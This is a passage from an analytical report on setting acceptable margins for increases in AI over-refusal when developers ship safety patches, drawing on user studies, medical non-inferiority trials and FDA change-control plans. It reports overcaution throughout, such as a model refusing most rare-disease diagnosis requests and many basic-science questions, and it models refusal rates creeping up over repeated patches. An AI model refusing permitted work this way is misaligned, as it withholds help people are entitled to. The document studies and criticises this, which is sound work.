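The acceptable rise in over-refusal depends on who the refused users are, what they lose and what the patch prevents, so no test can determine the margin. Two developers with identical test results could therefore choose different margins without either making a mistake. Studies of how refusals affect people, and of what losses people will accept, can inform the choice.

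### How people react to refusals

People who see an answer beside a refusal strongly prefer the answer. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put one prompt to two models and vote for the better response. Ordinary responses won 36% of their comparisons, and many of the rest were ties. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to current prices, won 16%. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, and only 4% when the other model gave an ordinary response.

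Some of those refusals were probably correct, since OpenAI's moderation software flagged 30% of the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds. Even on flagged prompts, the refusal won only 11% of the time, compared with 7% on unflagged prompts, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. A vote also only ranks the responses, so a developer can't use it to work out how much worse a refusal is than an answer.

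Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, measured how much less helpful people find refusals and partial answers than full answers. They gave 480 people a question and a motive, showed them a prepared response and collected 3,840 sets of ratings. For example, a participant might ask how companies prevent network intrusions, either as a security specialist or as someone planning to break in. On a seven-point scale of helpfulness, flat refusals scored 3.7 points lower than full answers, refusals with an explanation scored 3.1 lower, and partial answers, which gave general information without usable details, scored 1.4 lower.

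The participants' assigned motives had almost no effect on their satisfaction. They preferred full answers even when playing someone with bad intentions, so their ratings don't reflect the interests of anyone the answer might hurt. The partial answers were also deliberately vague, with no warning that they were incomplete, and some participants may have rated them well because they didn't notice what was missing.

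In a more recent experiment that also included false answers, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed 599 people responses to 18 general questions. Participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones, but still found them more satisfying than refusals. People who saw nine false answers and no refusals gave an average satisfaction of 3.38 out of 5, while those who saw eight false answers and two refusals with explanations gave 3.21. A developer who measured the cost of a refusal by satisfaction would conclude that a false answer is better than a refusal.

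In this experiment, explaining a refusal raised participants' satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91 when they met only two refusals. The rise was smaller when they met four, from 1.24 to 1.41, and could be due to chance. Each refusal may therefore do more harm as refusals become more common. The refusals were for lack of information, not safety, but this result probably matters for margins too.

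The harm from an unnecessary refusal also depends on who the users are. Kireyev estimated that a refusal by GPT-4o made people 7.6 percentage points less likely to send another message in general traffic, but only 2.9 points less likely in a sample with more risky prompts. A simple comparison of refused and answered conversations can exaggerate the effect, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does. For Koala-13B, the difference was 21 points before Kireyev adjusted for the content of the prompts and 3 points afterwards.

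### What ratings leave out

A rating describes how someone feels about a response, usually within seconds of reading it. It doesn't measure how an unnecessary refusal affects a student who never gets the explanation or a patient who stops looking for information.

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, before Anthropic narrowed its biology filter. They report in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* that it refused 222 of 1,273 questions from a set modelled on the American medical licensing exam. Most of the refused questions covered basic science. The published shares imply that the model refused about 30% of the basic science questions and 3% of the clinical ones, so a student revising biochemistry would have lost far more help than one revising diagnosis. The three other models in the study all correctly answered the same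 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, which suggests that most of these questions were not especially hard.

The same model, Fable 5, refused 1,115 of 1,122 requests to suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms of a rare disease. Claude Opus 4.8 refused none and included the right disease among its ten suggestions 57% of the time. A doctor who received a refusal from Fable 5 and had no other source of help would have lost that chance of seeing the right diagnosis.

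Ratings can also make a refusal look worse than it was. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 people, a mix of mental health professionals and people who used AI models for mental health support, and interviewed 16 of them. On a scale where 4 is neutral, they rated the short-term effects of refusals at 3.49 and the long-term effects at 4.07. One user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it was right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another would not call a crisis line because she feared for her privacy, so a referral to one was little use to her. The sample was small, and the refusals in the survey came mainly from complaints in the news and online, but the two cases show how the same refusal can do much more harm to one person than to another.

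Some groups may also have to work harder for the same answer. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) counts unnecessary requests for clarification as soft refusals and argues that they put an extra burden on marginalised users. An average rating would hide this burden if most users never encountered it.

### Asking people what loss they would accept

Medical researchers have more experience with this kind of trade-off. Olliaro and Vaillant (2019), in *Designing noninferiority tuberculosis treatment trials*, call non-inferiority trials "trials of 'trade-offs'" because a shorter treatment may be worth having even if it works slightly less well. In cancer care, according to *Assessing the Justification, Funding, Success, and Survival Outcomes of Randomized Noninferiority Trials*, such trials established that patients with bone metastases could safely receive a protective drug by injection every three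 months instead of monthly. Patients are unlikely to accept even a possible loss of effectiveness in the drugs that treat the cancer itself, according to the same review.

One way to find out what trade-offs people would accept is to ask them about a specific one. In *Noninferiority Margin Size and Acceptance of Trial Results*, Pong, Fowler and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 106 clinicians to read one of nine invented trial summaries. In each, critically ill children with blood infections received antibiotics for either 7 or 14 days. More children died after the shorter treatment, but the difference was within the trial's margin. The researchers asked the clinicians whether the result justified treating for 7 days.

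| Margin for extra deaths | Clinicians who accepted 7 days |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 24 of 33 (73%) |
| 10 points | 27 of 34 (79%) |
| 20 points | 17 of 39 (44%) |

Alarmingly, 17 clinicians accepted a margin of 20 extra deaths per 100 children in return for one less week of antibiotics. Some may have relied on the word "noninferior" without considering what the margin allowed. The way researchers ask also seems to affect the answers. Changing the death rate under the longer treatment had no clear effect on these clinicians' answers, but trial researchers who were asked in an earlier survey to name an acceptable increase tolerated larger increases when the initial risk was higher.

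A margin that satisfies professionals may not satisfy the people it affects. In *Perspectives of US Adults on Antimicrobial Trials With Noninferiority Designs*, more than half of respondents said they would not join a trial in which the new treatment might be up to 10% less effective. Joining a trial is a different decision from accepting its results, so the surveys don't directly contradict each other. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* recommends that patients, clinicians and researchers choose the margin together and consider how many extra bad outcomes they would accept per 100 patients.

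A developer could run a similar survey by describing a patch to users and randomly varying the stated number of extra refusals per 1,000 requests. The description should include what the patch prevents, and the survey should include potential victims of that harm. Users alone would probably set the margin too low, since they experience the refusals but rarely notice the benefit.

### Ten million harmless requests a day

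Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day. A margin of 0.5 percentage points allows up to 50,000 extra refusals a day. If the patch prevents 200 harmful answers a day, the developer is accepting up to 250 unnecessary refusals for each harmful answer prevented.

Suppose a refused user typically loses two minutes rewording the request. The 250 refusals then take about eight hours, so accepting the margin means giving up roughly a day of other people's work to prevent one harmful answer. That seems too much to stop an insulting joke, but worthwhile if the answer would have helped someone empty a pensioner's bank account. Users who never get an answer lose more than two minutes.

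The figure of 200 harmful answers prevented a day is also uncertain. It could come from 4,000 harmful requests a day and a patch that lowers the harm rate from 12% to 7%, as in the earlier example with 500 harmful prompts. The 95% interval for that drop ran from 2.4 to 7.6 points, or 96 to 304 harmful answers a day. The same margin would then allow about 160 to 520 refusals for each harmful answer prevented.

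Some people who are refused will get the harmful answer elsewhere. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, modelled users' choices on the website that Pasch studied. They found that strict moderation by commercial developers helps weaker open models compete for risky prompts. If half the 200 people get the answer from another model, the patch prevents only 100 harmful answers and causes up to 500 unnecessary refusals for each one.

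The largest worthwhile rise in over-refusal is

m = A × H / B

where A is the number of harmful answers prevented, B is the number of harmless requests and H is the number of unnecessary refusals that would be as bad as one harmful answer. At this margin, the costs and benefits of the patch exactly balance. The table uses 200 harmful answers prevented and 10 million harmless requests, with three illustrative values of H.

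| One harmful answer is as bad as | Margin for refusals | Margin if each is a fallback costing a quarter as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10 refusals | 0.02 points | 0.08 points |
| 250 refusals | 0.5 points | 2 points |
| 5,000 refusals | 10 points | 40 points |

The quarter is a rough estimate from one test. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself in Agents' Last Exam. On tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%, or about 23% lower. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others. On the medical exam questions in Okonkwo and colleagues' study, a fallback would have lowered accuracy very little, since Opus 4.8 scored 95% overall and Fable 5 scored 96.6% on the questions it answered. But none of the 1,945 requests that Fable 5 refused in that study fell back to another model, because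 the researchers used it through Anthropic's API.

A developer whose system uses both refusals and fallbacks can score each refusal as 1, each fallback as 0.25 and each full answer as 0, then apply the margin to the average score. A rise of 0.3 percentage points in refusals and 0.6 in fallbacks would count as 0.45 points and could pass a half-point margin if the test were large enough.

The low weight for a fallback assumes that users know about it and can check the answer or ask elsewhere. Willison reports that Anthropic originally hid one of Fable 5's safeguards because a hidden one could be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic later called this "the wrong tradeoff". A margin based only on the number of false positives would have favoured the hidden version.

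The largest margins in the table are not believable. If 40% of harmless requests went to a weaker model, many customers would leave, and each fallback would no longer cost the same as when fallbacks were rare, so the formula is most useful for small changes.

### Four bases for a margin

The easiest choice is a fixed convention, such as one percentage point for every patch. Everybody knows the rule in advance, and outsiders can compare results across patches and companies. A convention also makes it harder to choose a margin to suit the budget. *Through the looking glass* describes medical researchers who work out the largest trial they can afford and then justify the margin. However, a fixed margin doesn't take into account what the patch is for. In the example above, one point allows 100,000 extra refusals a day, whether the patch prevents jokes or malware.

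The noise between reruns of the same model is a weaker basis for the margin, because the extra refusals from a patch don't average out as noise does. Some developers may still prefer it because they can measure it without putting a value on avoiding an unnecessary refusal. They may also argue that users already live with this variation, so a change no larger than it should make little practical difference.

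It is also unclear whether to base the margin on how many answers switch between runs or on how much the overall score changes. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, 1.3% of about 25,000 answers switched. If those switches were independent and equally likely in either direction, the overall score would usually change by less than 0.15 points. With the same switch rate on a 500-question test, it could change by a full point. A margin based on variation in the score would therefore be wider for a developer who ran a smaller test.

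A margin based on the range of earlier results can allow a result worse than any of them, as a trial of remote first-aid training illustrates. *Innovative Tele-Instruction Approach Impacts Basic Life Support Performance* reports that between 45% and 64% of trainees in earlier studies had succeeded on one measure after standard teaching. The researchers used this 19-point range as their margin. If standard teaching had produced a 50% success rate in the new trial, remote teaching could have passed with a true rate just above 31%, well below the earlier minimum of 45%.

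A developer could instead set the margin as a share of the last upgrade's reduction in over-refusal. If that upgrade cut over-refusal from 5% to 3%, a margin of half the gain would be one percentage point. Users would still be better off than before the upgrade, a promise they can easily understand. This resembles the FDA's practice of preserving part of an older drug's effect, and it has the same weakness that a large past gain justifies a large new loss. If the last upgrade left over-refusal unchanged, the margin would be zero, however valuable the patch.

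Of these methods, only an explicit exchange rate, like the 250 refusals above, takes account of what the patch achieves. Critics can also dispute the number. For example, a security researcher can argue that 250 is too high for a particular kind of code, which is more productive than arguing about whether half a point is "small". But nobody can measure the rate directly, and a developer who wants to ship a patch can raise H until it passes. The developer therefore has to set H for each kind of harm before testing, preferably with people from outside the team.

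For ordinary harms, the best basis for the margin is an exchange rate between harms prevented and unnecessary refusals, with a conventional upper limit so that an optimistic estimate of the benefit can't justify a very large rise in refusals. The variation in results between reruns is still useful for planning how large the test should be. The gain from the last upgrade is worth reporting to users, but it is a poor reason to set a margin that allows more refusals.

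### Deciding without a margin

Once a developer has an exchange rate, the margin itself may seem unnecessary. The developer could add up the expected costs and benefits and ship any patch that does more good than harm. Measured in unnecessary refusals per day, the expected cost of a patch is

B × E(δ) + Σ Hₖ × Nₖ × E(hₖ)

E means the expected value given the evidence. The sum covers each kind of harm k, where Nₖ is the number of harmful requests per day, hₖ is the change in the harm rate and Hₖ is the number of refusals that would be as bad as one harmful answer. Since hₖ is negative when the patch reduces that harm, the developer ships the patch if the total is below zero.

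In the running example, the patch is expected to raise over-refusal by 0.6 points, or 60,000 refusals a day, and it prevents 200 harmful answers a day. If the developer considers one harmful answer as bad as 250 unnecessary refusals, the patch causes a net loss equivalent to 60,000 − 50,000 = 10,000 refusals a day, so the developer rejects it. If one harmful answer is as bad as 400 unnecessary refusals, the net loss is 60,000 − 80,000 = −20,000, which is a gain, so the developer accepts the patch. The developer breaks even at 300 unnecessary refusals per harmful answer.

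In the earlier case, patch A (10 points less harm, 1.1 points more over-refusal) failed the two separate tests and patch B (0.2 points less harm, 0.9 points more over-refusal) passed. On the traffic in this example, A adds 275 unnecessary refusals for each harmful answer it prevents, and B adds 11,250. The expected-cost rule would therefore accept A and reject B for any exchange rate between those values.

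It also treats uncertainty differently. A wide interval doesn't count against a patch by itself, because only the expected values enter the sum. It matters only when more evidence might change the decision and would be worth collecting. With an exchange rate of 400, the example patch looks worth shipping. But if the true rise is 1.28 points, at the top of its 95% interval, the patch does net damage equivalent to 48,000 refusals every day. Running a few thousand more test prompts would take little effort compared with that damage.

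The rule breaks down when one of the harms is rare and catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as 100 trillion unnecessary refusals, and somebody guesses that the patch lowers its probability by one in a billion each day. The expected benefit is then equivalent to avoiding 100,000 refusals a day, which is more than everything else in the example combined. If the guess is one in 100 billion, the benefit is only 1,000. If each ordinary harmful answer is considered as bad as 250 refusals, the developer would ship the patch under the first guess and reject it under the second.

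No test can distinguish between those guesses. Even if the model handles every harmful prompt in a test safely, the result can't rule out failure rates that small, and the probability that a harmful answer leads to a catastrophe is even harder to estimate. Whoever chooses the probability therefore effectively makes the decision, and the developer's measurements of over-refusal become irrelevant.

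Supporters of the expected-cost rule can reply that a margin also depends on a guess. A half-point margin for a patch that prevents 200 harmful answers implies that preventing each one is worth at least 250 unnecessary refusals. That is a good reason to state the exchange rate, but a margin limits how many unnecessary refusals a bad guess can cause. Under the expected-cost rule, a high enough guess about the expected harm from a catastrophe can justify refusing nearly everything.

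A developer can keep most of the rule's advantages by using it only for harms common enough to measure. Catastrophic harms need a separate limit on dangerous answers and a separate cap on refusals in the topics involved, such as virology. People who work on those topics should help set the cap. For other harms, the developer should publish the break-even value alongside its decision. Readers who know that a patch causes 300 unnecessary refusals for each harmful answer it prevents can judge whether it was worth shipping, even if they weigh refusals against harmful answers differently from the developer.

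## Repeated patches and repeated attempts

Suppose a developer releases twenty safety patches, one after another, and each raises over-refusal by 0.3 percentage points. Every patch can pass a test that allows an increase of up to half a point over the previous version, yet together they add 6 points. A model that refused 3% of harmless requests now refuses 9%. On a service with ten million harmless requests a day, that is 600,000 extra refusals.

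Larger tests make the problem worse. At the running example's 2.4% discordance rate, a patch with a true rise of 0.3 points has about an 8% chance of passing at a half-point margin with 2,000 prompts, and an 80% chance with 47,000. Each acceptance is correct under the developer's own rule because the true rise is below the margin, so measuring single patches more precisely can't stop the drift.

### Biocreep in drug trials

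Drug researchers call this biocreep. If each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, and then becomes the comparator for the next, a later drug could eventually be accepted even though it does nothing.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of 11 trials to find out when this happens. In the first trial, patients on placebo had bad outcomes at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. In each of the next ten, a new drug had to preserve at least half of the current standard's effect, and it became the new standard only if it also looked more effective. The researchers counted a drug as ineffective if its ratio was 1.1 or less. The ranges below cover different assumptions about the new drugs and the size of the trials.

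| Condition | Chains that approved an ineffective drug |
|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | 0–6% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 0–13% |
| That share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 0–16% |

Biocreep was therefore rare unless the constancy assumption failed. When the share of patients who could benefit kept falling, larger trials gave limited protection. Even with five times as many events, the worst rate was still 10%. Chains that went wrong tended to start with a trial that had greatly overestimated the first drug's effect.

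In the original setup, the new drugs were, on average, slightly weaker than the first drug. When the researchers instead made them slightly weaker than the current standard, the rate in one setting rose from zero to 23%. The second setup is closer to software, because developers usually build each patch on the current version, and its losses add to those of earlier patches.

There is little evidence that biocreep has happened in practice. GAO found no sign of it in the 18 drug approvals it examined, and FDA officials told GAO that companies would usually keep the same comparator unless a newer drug proved superior. But GAO reviewed the trials' designs, and it acknowledged that nobody can measure a decline towards placebo without a placebo group.

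*Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) collected results from 63 registered trials and found that the new treatments were slightly better on average. It concluded that a general decline was "not imminent", though individual treatments could still be worse. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) modelled how well the margins in 174 trials screened out worse treatments. If half of all new treatments were truly worse than the old ones, about 36% of those that passed would be worse. If 84% were truly worse, 68% of those that passed would be worse. The margins removed some inferior treatments, but the share of worse treatments among those that passed depended mostly on what companies chose to test.

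This makes the drug record less reassuring for safety patches, since companies often hope that a new drug will be better, whereas patches tend to increase refusals. Heart stents and valves may be a closer medical parallel. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* warns of biocreep when manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one, often with margins that allow the risk of a bad outcome to rise by more than half.

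Careless testing speeds up the decline. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A grader that misses refusals similarly raises the chance of wrongly accepting a patch, because it shrinks the measured rise in refusals for every patch in the chain.

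### Updates that make both measures worse

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng, Emerson and Simon studied biocreep in software that diagnoses disease. An update had to be better on either sensitivity or specificity and at most 5 points worse on the other. This resembles the rule that a patch must reduce harm and keep over-refusal within a margin.

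In one simulation, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points, alternating between them, and raised the other by 1.25 points. When the policy compared each update with the last approved version, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9% after about nine updates. When it compared each update with the first version, both stayed near 78%.

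The same can happen if a developer alternates between tightening and loosening a filter. With a half-point margin on each measure, these two changes could both pass:

| Change | Harm rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten the filter | −0.2 points | +0.4 points |
| Loosen it again | +0.4 points | −0.2 points |
| Both | +0.2 points | +0.2 points |

After ten such rounds, the system is 2 points worse on both measures, although every change improved one of them.

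Comparing every update only with the first version can also let bad updates through. In a second simulation, the models first improved and then alternately declined and recovered. By then the first version was so weak by comparison that many bad updates passed, and sensitivity ended at 75%. It ended at about 80% when each update had to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. This stricter policy also kept sensitivity near 78% in the first simulation. Even when every proposed update was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the simulation was only slightly lower under the stricter policy (about 75%) than when updates were compared only with the last approved version (77%).

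### A budget for the total rise

A developer can apply this by saving a reference version and limiting the total rise in over-refusal since then, in addition to the rise from each patch. Suppose the total limit is 2 points, each patch truly adds 0.3, and the current and reference versions differ on 4% of prompts. With about 12,600 fresh prompts for each test, the chance of meeting the total limit is:

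| Patches so far | True total rise | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 points | 99% |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 80% |
| 6 | 1.8 points | 20% |
| 7 | 2.1 points | Under 1% |

The developer has to run the reference version again instead of adding up the rises measured for each patch. If twenty patches were each tested separately with a standard error of 0.35 points, the sum would be uncertain by about 3 points either way. It would probably also be too low, because a patch is more likely to pass when its measured rise happens to be smaller than its true rise.

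A developer should fix a dangerous flaw even if the budget has run out. The team could release an urgent patch under a temporary wider limit, then look for older patches to narrow or remove. Some of these may block attacks that no longer work on the current model. The test measures total over-refusal, so any reduction frees part of the budget.

A total can still hide changes that cancel out. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose reporting how often the type of outcome changes between consecutive versions:

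D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is what version t does with request x, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a stronger model or a person. The measure is the discordance rate with more than two categories, so a developer could count fallbacks separately from refusals. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a permanent set of prompts, to catch old problems that return, and on a fresh set that reflects changes in use. They report no experiments.

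The measure doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, and it misses answers that get worse without becoming refusals, as they acknowledge. It also compares only neighbouring versions. If each of twenty updates changes 1% of outcomes, the last version could differ from the first on anywhere from 0% to 20% of requests. The developer should therefore calculate the same figure against the reference version and list new refusals and new answers separately.

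### Ten attempts at one patch

Retries weaken even a well-designed test. A patch that raises over-refusal by exactly the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing once. In ten independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22%

and in twenty attempts it is 40%. The calculation is the same if the team submits ten different patches that all lie at the margin and releases the first to pass.

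Teams also have honest reasons to try again. A test with 80% power fails a good patch one time in five, and a second attempt raises the patch's chance of passing at least once to 96%. Banning retries would reject some good patches and stop the team from repairing bad ones. A better rule limits the total risk of a false pass across all attempts. If the team allows itself ten attempts, it can run each at a 0.25% level instead of 2.5%, which keeps the overall risk just under 2.5% but takes about 70% more prompts per attempt. If it doesn't know how many attempts it will need, it can use 1.25% for the first, 0.625% for the second, and half the previous level for each one after that.

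Feng and colleagues use a similar error budget for a long series of updates. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again once the test is old enough. Otherwise, later tests would become so strict that hardly any update could pass. In their simulations, they allowed an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds.

All of this works only if the team records its failures. A useful log gives the date, version tested, margin, prompts used and interval for each attempt, including attempts at patches the team abandoned. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a published pass was the first attempt or the tenth.

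### Tuning a patch on its own test

Prompts that guided a repair can't test it fairly, and reusing test prompts can mislead a team even if it sees only the scores. Suppose a team compares ten candidate patches that each raise over-refusal by one point, and the measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.35 points. The patch that scores best will show a rise of only 0.46 points on average, but about one point on fresh prompts.

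The remedy is to keep development prompts separate from the prompts that decide acceptance. The team can use the development prompts as often as it likes. Somebody else should hold the acceptance prompts and run them only after the team has frozen the patch. Once the team has seen the results for individual acceptance prompts, those prompts should move to the development set. Feng and colleagues apply a strict form of this rule, testing each update only on data collected after the developer has proposed it. An AI developer could do the same by sampling harmless requests from the days after the patch is frozen, though people would have to check that they were harmless.

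Feng and colleagues also mention methods from machine-learning competitions, where entrants test many models on the same hidden data. One method, the Ladder, reveals a new best score only when it beats the previous best by a set amount, so entrants learn less from each submission. This could keep a scarce set of expert-written harmful prompts useful for longer. Harmless prompts are cheap to collect, so replacing them is simpler.

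### The FDA's plans for future changes

Makers of AI medical devices also update their products repeatedly. The FDA traditionally approved a fixed algorithm and reviewed later updates separately. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes changes in advance and can then make those the plan covers without a new marketing application for each, although some modifications still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

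The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan describes the intended modifications, the protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Acceptance criteria belong in the protocol.

ContaCT, software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, shows how such a plan could work. According to Feng and colleagues, it had 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity in its original evaluation. The table gives invented plans for software of this kind and for a chat model.

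| Part of the plan | Stroke software | Safety patches |
|---|---|---|
| Modifications | Retraining on more scans | Retrained filters, new thresholds and edits to the system prompt |
| Protocol | New scans, with a minimum sensitivity and specificity | Reference version, margins, fresh prompts and a limit on attempts |
| Impact assessment | Missed strokes and false alarms | Harms prevented, topics likely to be blocked, and interactions with earlier patches |

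A patch outside the plan, such as one that sends a whole new subject to a weaker model, would need a separate review. The template is useful because the developer must choose the rules before having a particular patch to defend. But criteria chosen in advance don't prevent biocreep if they compare each update only with the one before it. Feng and colleagues wrote their paper partly because the FDA's original 2019 proposal did not specify how the approval rules should work.

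An AI developer that writes its own plan also has no regulator to approve the plan or object when the company departs from it. An outside reviewer could do some of this. Regulators are still developing the approach. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum has finalised principles for such plans. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI before sale and monitor them afterward.

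### Replacing an old reference

The main objection to a fixed reference is that it goes out of date. A version built for short conversations is of little use for measuring over-refusal in a coding agent that works for hours. Users also make new kinds of requests, and the developer may no longer be able to run the old version with the current software.

Statistical guarantees also weaken as conditions change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods against biocreep limit errors only if the data distribution stays the same. When Feng and colleagues simulated models whose ranking kept changing over time, even their strict policy approved bad updates. Average sensitivity was 69%, compared with 71% if it had approved none.

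Running the reference on today's prompts removes part of the problem, since both versions then receive the same requests. It doesn't help when the reference has become too easy to match. If a new model refuses only 1% of harmless requests and the reference refused 3%, a 2-point budget would let later patches raise the rate to 5%. Another of Feng and colleagues' policies addresses this by replacing the benchmark when a newer version proves superior. A developer could similarly adopt a new reference once it has shown lower over-refusal without more harm, so that users keep the improvement.

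Sometimes the developer needs a new reference because the product has changed, even though the new version isn't better. It should then run both references on the old and new prompts, publish the differences, and carry over the budget already used. If patches have used 1.4 of the 2 points, the new reference starts with 0.6 left. Resetting the budget to 2 points every year would allow biocreep in larger steps, with a rise of up to 10 points in five years.

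Someone outside the team should approve the change, because the team benefits from a lenient reference. Abbas and colleagues make the same argument about operators who set their own risk budgets. Feng and colleagues suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic rules in between.

For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's original trials against placebo, so that the standard doesn't depend only on the latest comparison. A developer has no exact equivalent of those trials, but it can also cap the over-refusal rate itself, for example at 4% on a regularly refreshed sample of harmless requests. The cap would still apply if several replacement references had each been slightly too lenient.
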